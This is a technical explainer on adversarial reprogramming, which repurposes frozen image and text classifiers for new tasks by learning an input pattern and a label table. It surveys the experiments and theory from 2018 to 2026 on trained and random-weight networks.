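# Adversarial reprogramming: giving a fixed neural network a new task by changing only its input

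## How a network can be given a new task through its input

Adversarial reprogramming makes a neural network perform a new task without altering the network, by changing only its input and how its output is interpreted. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the method as a kind of attack, which is why it is called "adversarial". Later researchers used it to adapt models with few resources, often under the name "model reprogramming".

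*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates reprogramming with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. AlexNet has labels for a thousand kinds of object, including tench and goldfish, but none for handwritten digits. The reprogrammer first decides that "tench" will stand for 0, "goldfish" for 1, and so on up to 9. They then place a small picture of a handwritten 1 in the middle of a large image and fill the frame around it with a pattern computed in advance. AlexNet outputs "goldfish", which the reprogrammer reads as 1. A handwritten 0 in the same frame should produce "tench". The digit takes up 28 × 28 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, which leaves more than 49,000 pixels per colour channel for the frame.

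A classifier turns a list of numbers (here, pixel values) into a score for each of its labels and outputs the label with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually the ReLU, max(0, u), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Training means choosing the weights and biases to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. It calculates which direction to move each weight and bias to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats.

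### The set-up

Call the network f. Its weights never change, so it is the frozen model. The reprogrammer adds two functions around it. The input transformation, h_in, turns an input x of the new task into something f accepts, and the output mapping, h_out, turns a label of f into a label of the new task. The aim is that

h_out(f(h_in(x))) = the new task's correct answer for x

for as many x as possible. The notation is that of Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, who also spell out a condition the definition needs: h_in and h_out should be simple and cheap to compute. Without it the definition would be empty. An h_in that recognised the digit by itself and then submitted a photograph of a goldfish would satisfy the equation, and f would have contributed nothing.

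In the basic case, h_in(x) = x + p, where x is the small image padded with zeros to the network's input size and p is the adversarial program, a learned pattern that is the same for every input. A mask usually keeps p at zero where the small image sits, so a digit, for example, appears inside a frame. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the program easier to see, and the method works without it. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, write the additive case more generally as x + Mθ, where θ holds the learned numbers and the matrix M determines which directions in input space they can affect.

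The output mapping is often a table fixed in advance, and the labels it pairs can be unrelated. When Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers to count squares in an image, "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. Several old labels can also share one new meaning. In *Model Reprogramming*, Chen (2022) gives the example of an ImageNet model that classifies brain-connectivity data, where tench, goldfish and hammerhead all stand for autism spectrum disorder and the score for that diagnosis is the average of their three scores. Such a table can rename or merge labels, but it cannot split one. If f labels both a 3 and an 8 as "tench", no choice of h_out can distinguish them, so f itself has to separate the two digits.

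### Finding the program

The reprogrammer needs a set of labelled examples of the new task, such as handwritten digits with their correct values. The reprogrammer then uses ordinary gradient descent to reduce the loss, but adjusts the pixels of p instead of the weights of f, which stay fixed. The version that Zheng and colleagues use runs as follows.

1. Start with p = 0, and translate each example's correct answer into the label assigned to it (for a 1, "goldfish").
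2. Take a small batch of examples, add p to each, and run them through f.
3. Compute the loss, which is low when f gives each example its assigned label a high probability, and work out its gradient with respect to p, averaged over the batch.
4. Move every free pixel of p by a fixed small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any value that leaves the permitted pixel range.
5. Repeat over many batches, and keep the p with the lowest loss on the whole set.

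The averaging in the third step matters because a single p has to work for all the examples, and one might work better with a brighter pixel in the corner while another works better with a darker one. Elsayed and colleagues followed the same principle, but used a slightly different optimiser and kept the pixels in range with a smooth squashing function.

Computing these gradients requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, has to estimate the gradients from many queries, which Chen describes as workable but indirect. Once p has been computed, the user only has to add it to each new input, run the frozen model, and look up the resulting label in the table.

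### What sets it apart from its neighbours

The technique grew out of work on adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial example is an input with a small change, computed for that input, that makes a classifier mislabel it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of an ImageNet classifier with an alteration too faint for a person to notice. The attacker wants an error, or at most one particular wrong label, whereas a reprogrammer wants correct answers to a different question, including for inputs whose answers the reprogrammer does not know. The program also does not need to be faint, because the framed digit does not have to pass for a normal photograph.

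A universal perturbation comes closer to reprogramming, because it is also one pattern added to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found almost invisible patterns that changed the predicted label of about 78 to 94 per cent of unseen photographs, depending on the network. In the network they examined most closely, the pattern drove most images towards a few dominant labels. This is enough to cause errors but would be useless for reading digits, where the same pattern has to send 0s to one label and 1s to another.

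Transfer learning also adapts a trained network to a new task, but it does so by continuing to train some or all of the weights. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contrast as one between modifying the model to suit the task and modifying the task to suit the model, and places both reprogramming and prompts for language models in the second group. The distinction is not always sharp. Chen notes that some reprogramming studies replace the fixed label table with a trainable linear layer on top of the model's outputs. This is close to the form of transfer learning that needs the least computation, which retrains only the last layer, and in such a study a good result may be partly due to the new layer rather than the program.

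### The program as a set of biases

Adding a fixed pattern to the input looks like a weak intervention. How weak depends on what it does to the first layer. Write W for the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per unit. Then

W(x + p) = Wx + Wp.

Adding a fixed pattern p to the input x changes the first layer's weighted sum from Wx to W(x + p) = Wx + Wp. The term Wp does not depend on x, so it acts as a bias added to each unit. Someone who could edit the network's parameters could therefore reproduce the effect of any p by leaving the input alone and adding Wp to the first-layer biases.

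Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used the same identity to cancel a shift in the input in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, a study of methods for explaining a network's outputs. They added a constant vector m to every input and subtracted w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights w. The resulting network gave the same outputs on the shifted data as the original network gave on the unshifted data. Adversarial reprogramming shifts the input without correcting the biases.

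The biases a program can produce depend on the network's first layer. The program has d adjustable numbers, one for each input coordinate, and the first layer has k units. If k is at most d and the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, the reprogrammer can choose any biases and solve for the p that produces them, as Englert and Lazić do in their proof. With more units than input coordinates, only some combinations are possible. In an image network, the frame restricts the biases further, because the first layer applies small filters to small patches, and a unit whose patch lies wholly inside the digit gets no shift from the frame. The digit and the program first combine in units whose patches straddle the border, and then in deeper layers.

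Adding a constant can still improve a network's performance considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models by adding one learned vector per layer, identical for every input. Mean accuracy over 17 tasks rose from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. These numbers do not carry over to reprogramming, which can add a vector only at the first layer. But their explanation also applies to reprogramming. The same vector can affect inputs differently because later layers combine it with a state that varies from input to input.

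### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

That explanation depends on the later layers being nonlinear. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that computes a weighted sum w·x of the input x and compares it with a threshold. Adding a program p to the input changes the sum to w·x + w·p. Since w·p is the same for every input, adding it is equivalent to moving the threshold. This makes one answer more likely overall but doesn't change how much each feature counts.

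Suppose a model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, computes 2x₁ + x₂, and outputs A if the result exceeds 1.5 and B otherwise. The inputs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the model outputs A exactly when x₁ = 1. If the new task is to output A exactly when x₂ = 1, (0, 1) must score above the threshold and (1, 0) below it. No program can achieve this, because (1, 0) scores one point higher and any program adds the same amount to both scores. A program can therefore get at most three of the four inputs right, and swapping the meanings of A and B does not help.

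Now put each feature through a ReLU first, so that the model computes 2·max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). On the original inputs nothing changes, since none of them is negative. With the program p = (−1, 1), though, the two models come apart:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Wanted answer | Either model, no program | Linear model with p | ReLU model with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 3 → A | 2 → A | 2 → A |
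| (1, 0) | B | 2 → A | 1 → B | 1 → B |
| (0, 1) | A | 1 → B | 0 → B | 2 → A |
| (0, 0) | B | 0 → B | −1 → B | 1 → B |

The program sets a bias that makes the first unit's ReLU output zero whatever x₁ is. This in effect changes a weight, because the weight of 2 is still there but no longer affects the answer, which now depends only on the second feature.

Linearity makes a model easy to fool but hard to reprogram. Goodfellow and colleagues used the equation w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η to explain why many tiny changes to an input, each matching the sign of its weight, add up to a large change in a linear model's score. Their attack raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. It could raise the scores of one digit and lower those of the other, because it could change each input differently. A reprogrammer must add the same p to every input, which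 in a linear model shifts every score by the same amount, w·p.

Nonlinearity is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient. The ReLU model in the table could take on the new task because one of its units already responded to x₂, and a program can only silence or amplify what the frozen weights compute. In a real network, such useful units might come from training, or they might occur by chance in any sufficiently large collection of random weights. The early evidence favoured training. Elsayed and colleagues easily reprogrammed trained ImageNet classifiers and mostly failed when the same architectures had random weights, though they suspected that poor scaling of those weights might be the cause. Englert and Lazić later proved that a random two-layer ReLU network can be reprogrammed to near-perfect accuracy on a simple task, so training is not always necessary.

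## Experiments on trained image classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues tried reprogramming on six ImageNet classifiers that were 76 to 80 per cent accurate on their original task. Three belong to the Inception family and three to the ResNet family, both standard designs for image recognition. The researchers took the trained weights from a public library, froze them, and fitted a separate program for each network and each new task. They presented the results at ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference.

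"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" compares the method to two older techniques from computer security. In parasitic computing, someone gets a remote machine to solve a problem by exploiting quirks of its communication protocols. In a "weird machine", carefully built inputs make a computer run code of the attacker's choice. Adversarial reprogramming changes only the task the neural network performs and doesn't give the attacker access to the computer that hosts it.

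### Fitting the programs

The program has the form

p = tanh(W ⊙ M).

Here W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel (not the weight matrix of the previous section). M is the mask, with 0 under the small image and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The tanh function keeps every pixel between −1 and 1, the input range for these networks.

The first ten ImageNet labels, which happen to be seven fish and three birds, stand for the ten classes of every new task. For a training image x, the fitting procedure lowers

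−log P(assigned label | x + p) + λ‖W‖²,

where P is the probability that the frozen model gives to the assigned label. The second term is a penalty: ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of W, and λ is a small constant (0.01 or 0.05). It discourages extreme pixel values, to reduce the risk that the program fits accidents of the training examples.

Fitting takes a lot of computation. For handwritten digits, Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 steps with 400 digits each, or about 400 passes through the training set. For small photographs, they ran 300,000 steps.

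### Accuracy on three new tasks

The new tasks were counting white squares, reading digits from MNIST (a standard set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits), and classifying CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The table gives reprogramming accuracy in per cent. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are for test images not used to fit the program.

| Frozen model | Counting squares | MNIST | MNIST with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 |
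|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 |

The counting result is the most striking and probably the least informative. Each image contains one to ten identical squares on a grid of 16 positions, so only 58,650 different images exist. Training used millions of images, so almost all of the 100,000 evaluation images had probably already appeared in training.

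MNIST is a better test because it has separate test digits. For every network, accuracy on the test digits was within about half a percentage point of accuracy on the training digits, so the programs had not simply memorised examples.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Overfitting explains little of this, because the programs reached only 60 to 73 per cent accuracy even on the photographs used to train them. Elsayed and colleagues note that the test accuracy is close to that of ordinary fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. They leave open whether no better program exists or gradient descent fails to find one.

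### The controls

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether ImageNet networks can classify digits because digits, like photographs, contain edges and curves. They shuffled the pixels of the digits, which made each digit look like static. Accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent, and in four of the six networks it was higher than for normal digits. So reprogramming does not need the new images to resemble the old ones. The trained weights might still be useful for some other reason, since the same weights processed the shuffled digits. A fixed shuffle also destroys no information. A linear classifier would do equally well on shuffled digits, because its weights could be shuffled to match.

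Another control used an Inception V3 that had gone through adversarial training, a common defence in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. Reprogramming accuracy on MNIST was 97.52 per cent, against 97.53 per cent for the ordinary Inception V3. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the program for the defended network had a weaker penalty and more training steps. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the defence did not help because it guards against small changes to the original kind of image, whereas a program can be large and is combined with images of another kind.

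The remaining controls, all using Inception V3 and MNIST, tested whether the program could be made less visible. Shrinking the frame to a small border lowered accuracy but did not stop reprogramming. Reprogramming also still worked when the researchers limited every pixel of the program to a small percentage of its range, which made the program almost invisible. Finally, they hid both program and digit in an ordinary ImageNet photograph. They scattered the digit's pixels across the image, scaled digit and program down to a faint pattern, and added the result to the photograph. The network still classified the digits, though again less accurately. The photograph was the same for every digit, so it was effectively part of the constant pattern. The experiment therefore shows that a person looking at the input may notice nothing odd, but not that the method works with a new photograph each time.

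### The size of the program

A 299 × 299 pixel image has 268,203 values across its three colour channels. The digit takes up 2,352 of them, leaving 265,851 adjustable values in the frame. A stand-alone linear classifier for MNIST, which uses no other network, has 7,850 parameters (one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, plus ten biases) and gets roughly nine digits in ten right. The reprogrammer therefore adjusts about 34 times as many values as this classifier has parameters.

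The frozen model still has to tell the digits apart, because the program is the same for all of them. But the program has 266,000 adjustable values, which weakens the idea that it is a short instruction unlocking an ability the model already had. With that many values and 60,000 labelled digits, the fitting procedure can select from a huge range of functions the network can compute. High accuracy on MNIST shows that this range includes a decent digit classifier, but not that training on photographs put it there or that the frozen model has learned anything about digits.

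The fixed label table also limits the design, because it uses only the model's top label out of a thousand and ignores the rest of the output. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this loses. It reports that a trained program with a random one-to-one table reaches 63.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, another ImageNet network, which is within the range that Elsayed and colleagues found. The paper's own method runs each labelled image through the frozen model once, records all thousand scores, and calculates a linear rule that separates the new classes, without training a program. Its accuracy was 86.2 per cent.

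Part of that gain may come from enlarging the photographs, which the older method left small. Li and colleagues also compared the methods with every image stretched to full size and the program laid over it. A trained program with a one-to-one table reached 68.9 per cent, while an untrained program with the linear rule reached 86.9. The thousand scores evidently held far more information about CIFAR-10 than the table used, so much of the weak CIFAR-10 result may come from how the reprogrammer reads the output. However, the linear rule is itself a classifier with about 10,000 fitted numbers, and it accounts for nearly all of the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

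The results were different on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the linear rule alone reached only 60.6 per cent accuracy in the same full-size setting. Training the program for 20 passes raised accuracy to 84.7 per cent. The program seems to matter most when the frozen model's ordinary responses do not separate the new classes.

### A first-order model of success

Zheng and colleagues first tried to reprogram CWNet, a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits, to classify MNIST digits. They expected this to be easier than reprogramming an ImageNet model because both tasks involve handwritten digits, but it failed however they tuned the procedure.

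To explain it, they approximated the loss by a straight line. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the pixels of the frame, before any program is present, and let g be the average of these gradients over all n examples. For a program p, the average loss is then roughly

L(p) ≈ L(0) + p·g.

The term L(0) is the loss with an empty frame. The reprogrammer can affect only p·g, and each pixel of p has to lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is easy to find one pixel at a time: set p_j to −1 where g_j is positive and to +1 where g_j is negative. Pixel j then contributes −|g_j|, and the total change in the loss is

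−(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = −‖g‖₁.

The largest possible reduction equals the ℓ₁ norm of the average gradient g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A different limit on the program p changes only the norm. For example, if p can have Euclidean length at most ε, the largest reduction is ε times the Euclidean length of g.

Two things make ‖g‖₁ large. One is a large frame, because every pixel adds a term to the sum. The other is agreement between examples, because gradients with opposite signs cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with the gradient alignment

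r = ‖g‖₁ / ((1/n) Σ ‖g_i‖₁),

which lies between 0 and 1. Take two examples with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Both losses fall when the first pixel gets darker, but the second pixel helps one example exactly as much as it hurts the other. The average is (2, 0), with norm 2, while each separate gradient has norm 3, so r = 2/3.

Perfect alignment, r = 1, requires that no pixel has a positive gradient for one example and a negative gradient for another. The gradients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) meet this condition because they concern different pixels, even though they are at right angles. Zheng and colleagues wrongly conclude from this example that right angles are enough for perfect alignment, and that high-dimensional inputs therefore favour it. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, but they give r = 1/2. Random gradients in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles,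 yet their signs conflict everywhere, and r shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

### Results on trained networks

The experiments covered 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. Four used untrained networks and are described in the next section. Besides CWNet, Zheng and colleagues used AlexNet and EfficientNet, a newer image classifier. They fitted each program on 5,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. For ImageNet models they kept only the scores of the first ten labels, so the correct label did not also have to outscore the other 990. The table gives nine of the results for trained networks, in per cent. "Chinese" stands for the Chinese digits.

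| Original task → new task | Frozen model | Accuracy with empty frame | Reprogramming accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Chinese | EfficientNet | 5.3 | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet → Chinese | AlexNet | 2.5 | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | EfficientNet | 14.3 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | AlexNet | 11.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.3 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
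| MNIST → Chinese | AlexNet | 12.8 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| MNIST → Chinese | CWNet | 9.5 | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Chinese → MNIST | AlexNet | 9.9 | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese → MNIST | CWNet | 9.9 | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |

The AlexNet rows are the most useful because the architecture is the same in each. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet reached 90.1 per cent on MNIST, while one trained on Chinese digits reached 21.8 per cent. What a network learned before clearly matters, and similarity between the tasks gives no advantage. Accuracy with an empty frame was near chance throughout and had no visible relation to the final accuracy.

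Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the frozen model has learned a complicated function. They argue that even a large network learns a fairly simple function from a small and simple data set, because many of its layers end up doing much the same thing. The results in the table fit this explanation, but the experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the variety of the images, their number and the number of labels all change together. ImageNet has about 1.2 million images in a thousand categories, while the Chinese digits data set has 7,000 training images in ten. The researchers list the effect of the number of classes as an open question.

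Zheng and colleagues also varied the size of the frame. Enlarging it from a 64-pixel square to the full 224 pixels raised accuracy on MNIST from 70.6 to 90.6 per cent for EfficientNet and from 76.5 to 90.1 per cent for AlexNet. The larger frame has about 15 times as many adjustable values around an MNIST digit, so even the small frame achieves most of the accuracy with far fewer values. They therefore treat frame size as a minor factor and gradient alignment as the main one.

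### Does gradient alignment explain the results?

Across the 14 combinations, alignment after fitting the program has a correlation of 0.98 with reprogramming accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Alignment before fitting shows no significant correlation with accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to two outliers, the networks trained on Chinese digits and reprogrammed for MNIST. But these are the failures the theory was meant to explain, and they should have been the easiest cases judging by their alignment before fitting.

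Englert and Lazić object that a correlation with alignment after reprogramming is unsurprising and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success. By the time someone can measure this alignment, they can also measure the accuracy directly.

Success may even produce alignment, rather than the other way round. When a program works, most examples have almost no loss left, so their gradients are close to zero. The few remaining errors dominate both averages in the formula for r, and a handful of gradients cancels less completely than thousands do. When a program fails, thousands of examples still have large gradients. Unless the program's pixels have reached their limits, these gradients must nearly cancel, or the program could still improve. In both cases r tracks accuracy without causing it. In a small counterexample to the correlation from the frame-size experiment, enlarging the frame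 from 64 to 128 pixels for EfficientNet on Chinese digits raised accuracy from 89.9 to 96.0 per cent while alignment fell from 17.8 to 14.5.

The straight-line approximation is also compatible with the previous section's result that a linear model cannot be reprogrammed. The approximation is linear in p, with a separate slope g_i for each example, but it does not assume that the network is linear in the whole input. Suppose a network computed x·p, multiplying each digit pixel by a matching frame pixel. Its score would be exactly linear in p, yet the reprogrammer could give the digit any weights they liked. Reprogramming needs an interaction between x and p, as Elsayed and colleagues had said.

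However, ‖g‖₁ can be large without any such interaction. For example, a linear model with two classes, A and B, might initially put every input in A. The inputs from A then have little loss and tiny gradients, while the inputs from B have large gradients that all point the same way along the model's weight vector. Alignment is therefore close to 1, and the approximation correctly predicts that a program can greatly lower the loss, but the program does so only by moving the threshold. Once the threshold is in the best place, the gradients from A and B cancel, alignment drops to zero, and the model is no better at telling A from B than before.

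The networks trained on Chinese digits followed the same pattern. Before fitting, they assigned the MNIST digits to one or a few labels, and alignment was above 92 per cent. Afterwards, alignment was about 5 per cent and accuracy was around 20 per cent. This is consistent with these networks responding almost linearly to the frame, but does not prove it. The first-order model can be used to calculate how far the loss can fall at the start, but not to distinguish a program that separates the classes from one that merely shifts all the scores.

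### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 survey by Ye and colleagues attributes reprogrammability to the same sensitivity to small input changes that makes adversarial examples possible. Sensitivity is surely necessary, since a network that ignored its frame could not take on a new task. But adversarial training, which aims to reduce this sensitivity, hardly changed Inception V3's reprogramming accuracy, which is evidence against sensitivity as the main explanation.

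Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, offer a criterion that handles the linear case better. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for each example of the new task. Each entry compares two examples by asking how similarly their outputs respond to small changes in the adjustable numbers (formally, it is the inner product of two gradients). If the outputs can move independently of each other, the smallest eigenvalue of this table, λ_min, is large. If some combination of outputs always stays put, λ_min is zero. Chung and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average squared error on the training examples is at most

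σ/(σ + λ_min) × ‖Y‖²/N,

where σ is a positive constant that stabilises the fit, Y holds the correct answers, and N is the number of examples. The larger λ_min, the smaller the error has to be.

In a linear model with a single score and a fixed output mapping, every example responds to p in the same way, so all entries of the table are equal and λ_min is zero as soon as there are two examples. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a linear model, even when gradient alignment is close to 1. Chung and colleagues also derive a link between the eigenvalues for the original and reprogrammed models, which would explain why better source models tend to be easier to reprogram.

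However, the bound relies on strong assumptions. The reprogrammed model has to be very wide, the frozen model has to behave like a kernel method, and the output mapping is a trainable matrix instead of a fixed table. The bound also gives no useful guarantee for the original MNIST experiment, even though reprogramming worked there. The 60,000 digits have ten outputs each, and 265,851 adjustable values cannot change all 600,000 outputs independently, so λ_min is zero in that case too.

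*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye et al., 2026) examines whether the program or the output mapping is responsible when even the best available pair falls short. For models that reveal only their top label, Ye and colleagues prove that the shortfall splits exactly into two parts. The first is lost information, which occurs when the frozen model gives the same label to inputs that need different answers. The second is a restricted output mapping, which occurs when the labels separate the inputs but the permitted mappings cannot use that separation.

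One experiment tested this on two small networks trained on upright MNIST digits. The new task was to say whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. The input transformation either left the image alone or chose one of four rotations. The output mapping either assigned "odd" and "even" freely to the ten digits or split them at a single threshold, such as "5 and above". With 3,200 examples, one network had an error rate of 39.8 per cent with free assignment but no rotation, and 36.1 per cent with rotation but only a threshold. With both rotation and free assignment, the error was 1.0 per cent, and 50 examples were enough to reach it. The test is clean but easy, because one of the four rotations undoes the change, and no such ready-made solution exists when the input transformation is a learned frame.

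The same distinction helps explain the failures that Zheng and colleagues found. They estimated that a better label table would help the networks trained on Chinese digits with at most three of the ten MNIST digits, because those networks assigned nearly every input to a few labels. This suggests that the main problem is lost information, which a different table would not fix. The reprogrammer would need either a program that separates the digits or access to the model's full scores.

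## Experiments on networks with random weights

To test whether reprogramming depends on training, Elsayed and colleagues gave their six architectures random weights and fitted a program for MNIST to each. Five of the networks reached only 10 to 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 to 98 per cent for the trained versions. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93.3 per cent.

The two lowest scores were 11.35 per cent for Inception-ResNet V2 and 10.32 per cent for ResNet V2 152. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones and 1,032 are twos, so a network would get exactly these scores by labelling every image a one or every image a two. The two programs had therefore almost certainly failed to separate any digits. Among the ResNets, accuracy fell with depth, from 93.3 per cent with 50 layers to 17.6 with 101 and 10.3 with 152.

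Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters for reprogramming. The random networks' failure surprised them because other researchers had shown that very wide networks can perform tasks without specially trained weights in their middle layers, and had used random networks to generate images. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the random networks might have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights. As with CIFAR-10, they left open whether a good program existed.

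Zheng and colleagues got similar results with two other architectures. An untrained AlexNet reached 20.5 per cent on MNIST and 28.7 per cent on Chinese digits. An untrained EfficientNet reached 11.8 and 9.0 per cent, exactly its accuracy with an empty frame, so fitting the program did not improve it. Before fitting, gradient alignment was 4 to 7 per cent in the untrained networks and 13 to 29 per cent in networks trained on ImageNet. This agrees with their first-order model, but the low alignment could come from either the lack of training or a fault in how they set up the random networks.

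The early evidence was summed up in the statement that reprogramming "usually fails when applied to untrained networks". *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), a study of defences, repeats this almost word for word.

### Text classifiers

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, ran a similar comparison on text. A reprogrammer cannot add a pattern of numbers to a word, so their program is a table that replaces each token (a word or a character) with one from the frozen model's vocabulary, depending on the token itself and the two on either side. One program turned the surname Hong into "sport cremat substance university is off". A classifier trained to sort questions by type labelled this as a question about an entity, the label that stood for "Korean" in the new task.

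They tested three kinds of network on 15 combinations of network, original task and new task. With trained networks, accuracy was between 83.5 and 99.7 per cent. With random weights, it depended heavily on the architecture:

| Random network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads the text in order, updating a memory) | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Bidirectional LSTM (reads it in both directions) | 63.1 | 84.0 |
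| Convolutional network | 33.5 | 93.1 |

The LSTM got its highest score on a task with only two classes, so that score is no better than guessing. The other two architectures sometimes scored nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones. On the sentiment of Arabic tweets, for example, a convolutional network with random weights reached 84.3 per cent and a trained one 87.0.

That result came from a network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Accuracy on the same tweets was 76.3 per cent with a vocabulary of 1,205 words and 60.0 per cent with one of 90 characters. The replacement table grows with the vocabulary, from about 430,000 entries for the smallest to 48 million for the largest, so some of the success may be due to the size of the table.

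Neekhara and colleagues also trained a one-layer classifier that, like the program, looks at five tokens at a time. It reached 74.8 per cent on the tweets and 71.5 per cent on a surname task, where a random convolutional network with a program reached 93.1 per cent. They present this classifier as evidence that reprogramming exploits what the frozen model has learned, but random networks beat it too, so an untrained network can also contribute something useful. They concluded that training matters, but repeated the doubt about badly scaled weights.

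### The fault in the untrained networks

Englert and Lazić identified a scaling problem. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers subtracts the mean of its incoming signals and divides by their standard deviation, so the next layer receives signals of similar size. It also keeps a running record of the means and variances. After training, it uses the recorded values, so the result for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

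An untrained network has no such record, so the standard software uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Subtracting 0 and dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the network behaves as if it had no batch-normalisation layers, even though its design relies on them. In a deep network, small errors of scale can build up. If each of 50 layers shrinks the signals by a tenth, about 0.5 per cent of their original size remains, and if each enlarges them by a tenth, they grow more than a hundredfold. This may be why the deeper ResNets did so much worse in the first experiments.

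The remedy is simple:

1. Draw the network's weights at random, as usual.
2. Generate 50 images of pure noise, with every pixel chosen at random.
3. Pass this one batch through the network. Each batch-normalisation layer records the mean and variance of the signals that reach it, and normalises them before passing them on.
4. Freeze the whole network, including the recorded values, and only then start fitting a program.

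This procedure gives the network no information about photographs or digits. A fixed shift and rescaling could be built into the random weights and biases, so the result is still a random network with better scaling.

### Two ways of combining image and program

Englert and Lazić tested six architectures, four of which were among the original six (Inception V3 and the three ResNet V2 networks). The other two were EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, an older version of ResNet V2 50. The researchers kept the label table from the first experiments, trained each program for 20 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images, and repeated every experiment with five different random networks.

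They combined digit and program in two ways. The framing scheme is the original one, with a number r that sets the digit's width as a fraction of the program's width. In the blending scheme, they enlarged the digit to the full size of the program and mixed the two:

combined image = v·I + (1 − v)·P.

Here I is the enlarged digit, P is the program, and v is the digit's weight, between 0 and 1. At v ≈ 0.046, the digit is only faintly visible.

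Blending still adds the same pattern, (1 − v)·P, to every input. Unlike a frame, a blended program reaches every first-layer unit that the digit reaches.

The experiments covered nine values of r and nine of v, so the MNIST results come from 540 separate programs. Blending generally gave higher and more consistent accuracy. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent at v ≈ 0.046 for MNIST and two data sets of the same size and format: Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

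| Random network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception V3 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

The best value of v depends on the network. At v ≈ 0.46, EfficientNet-B0 reached 95.1 per cent on MNIST, while Inception V3 reached only 56.7 per cent and ResNet V2 152 only 23.8 per cent. EfficientNet-B0 also had the highest scores on the harder data sets, with 82.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 81.4 per cent on Kuzushiji-MNIST, each at the best value of v for that data set.

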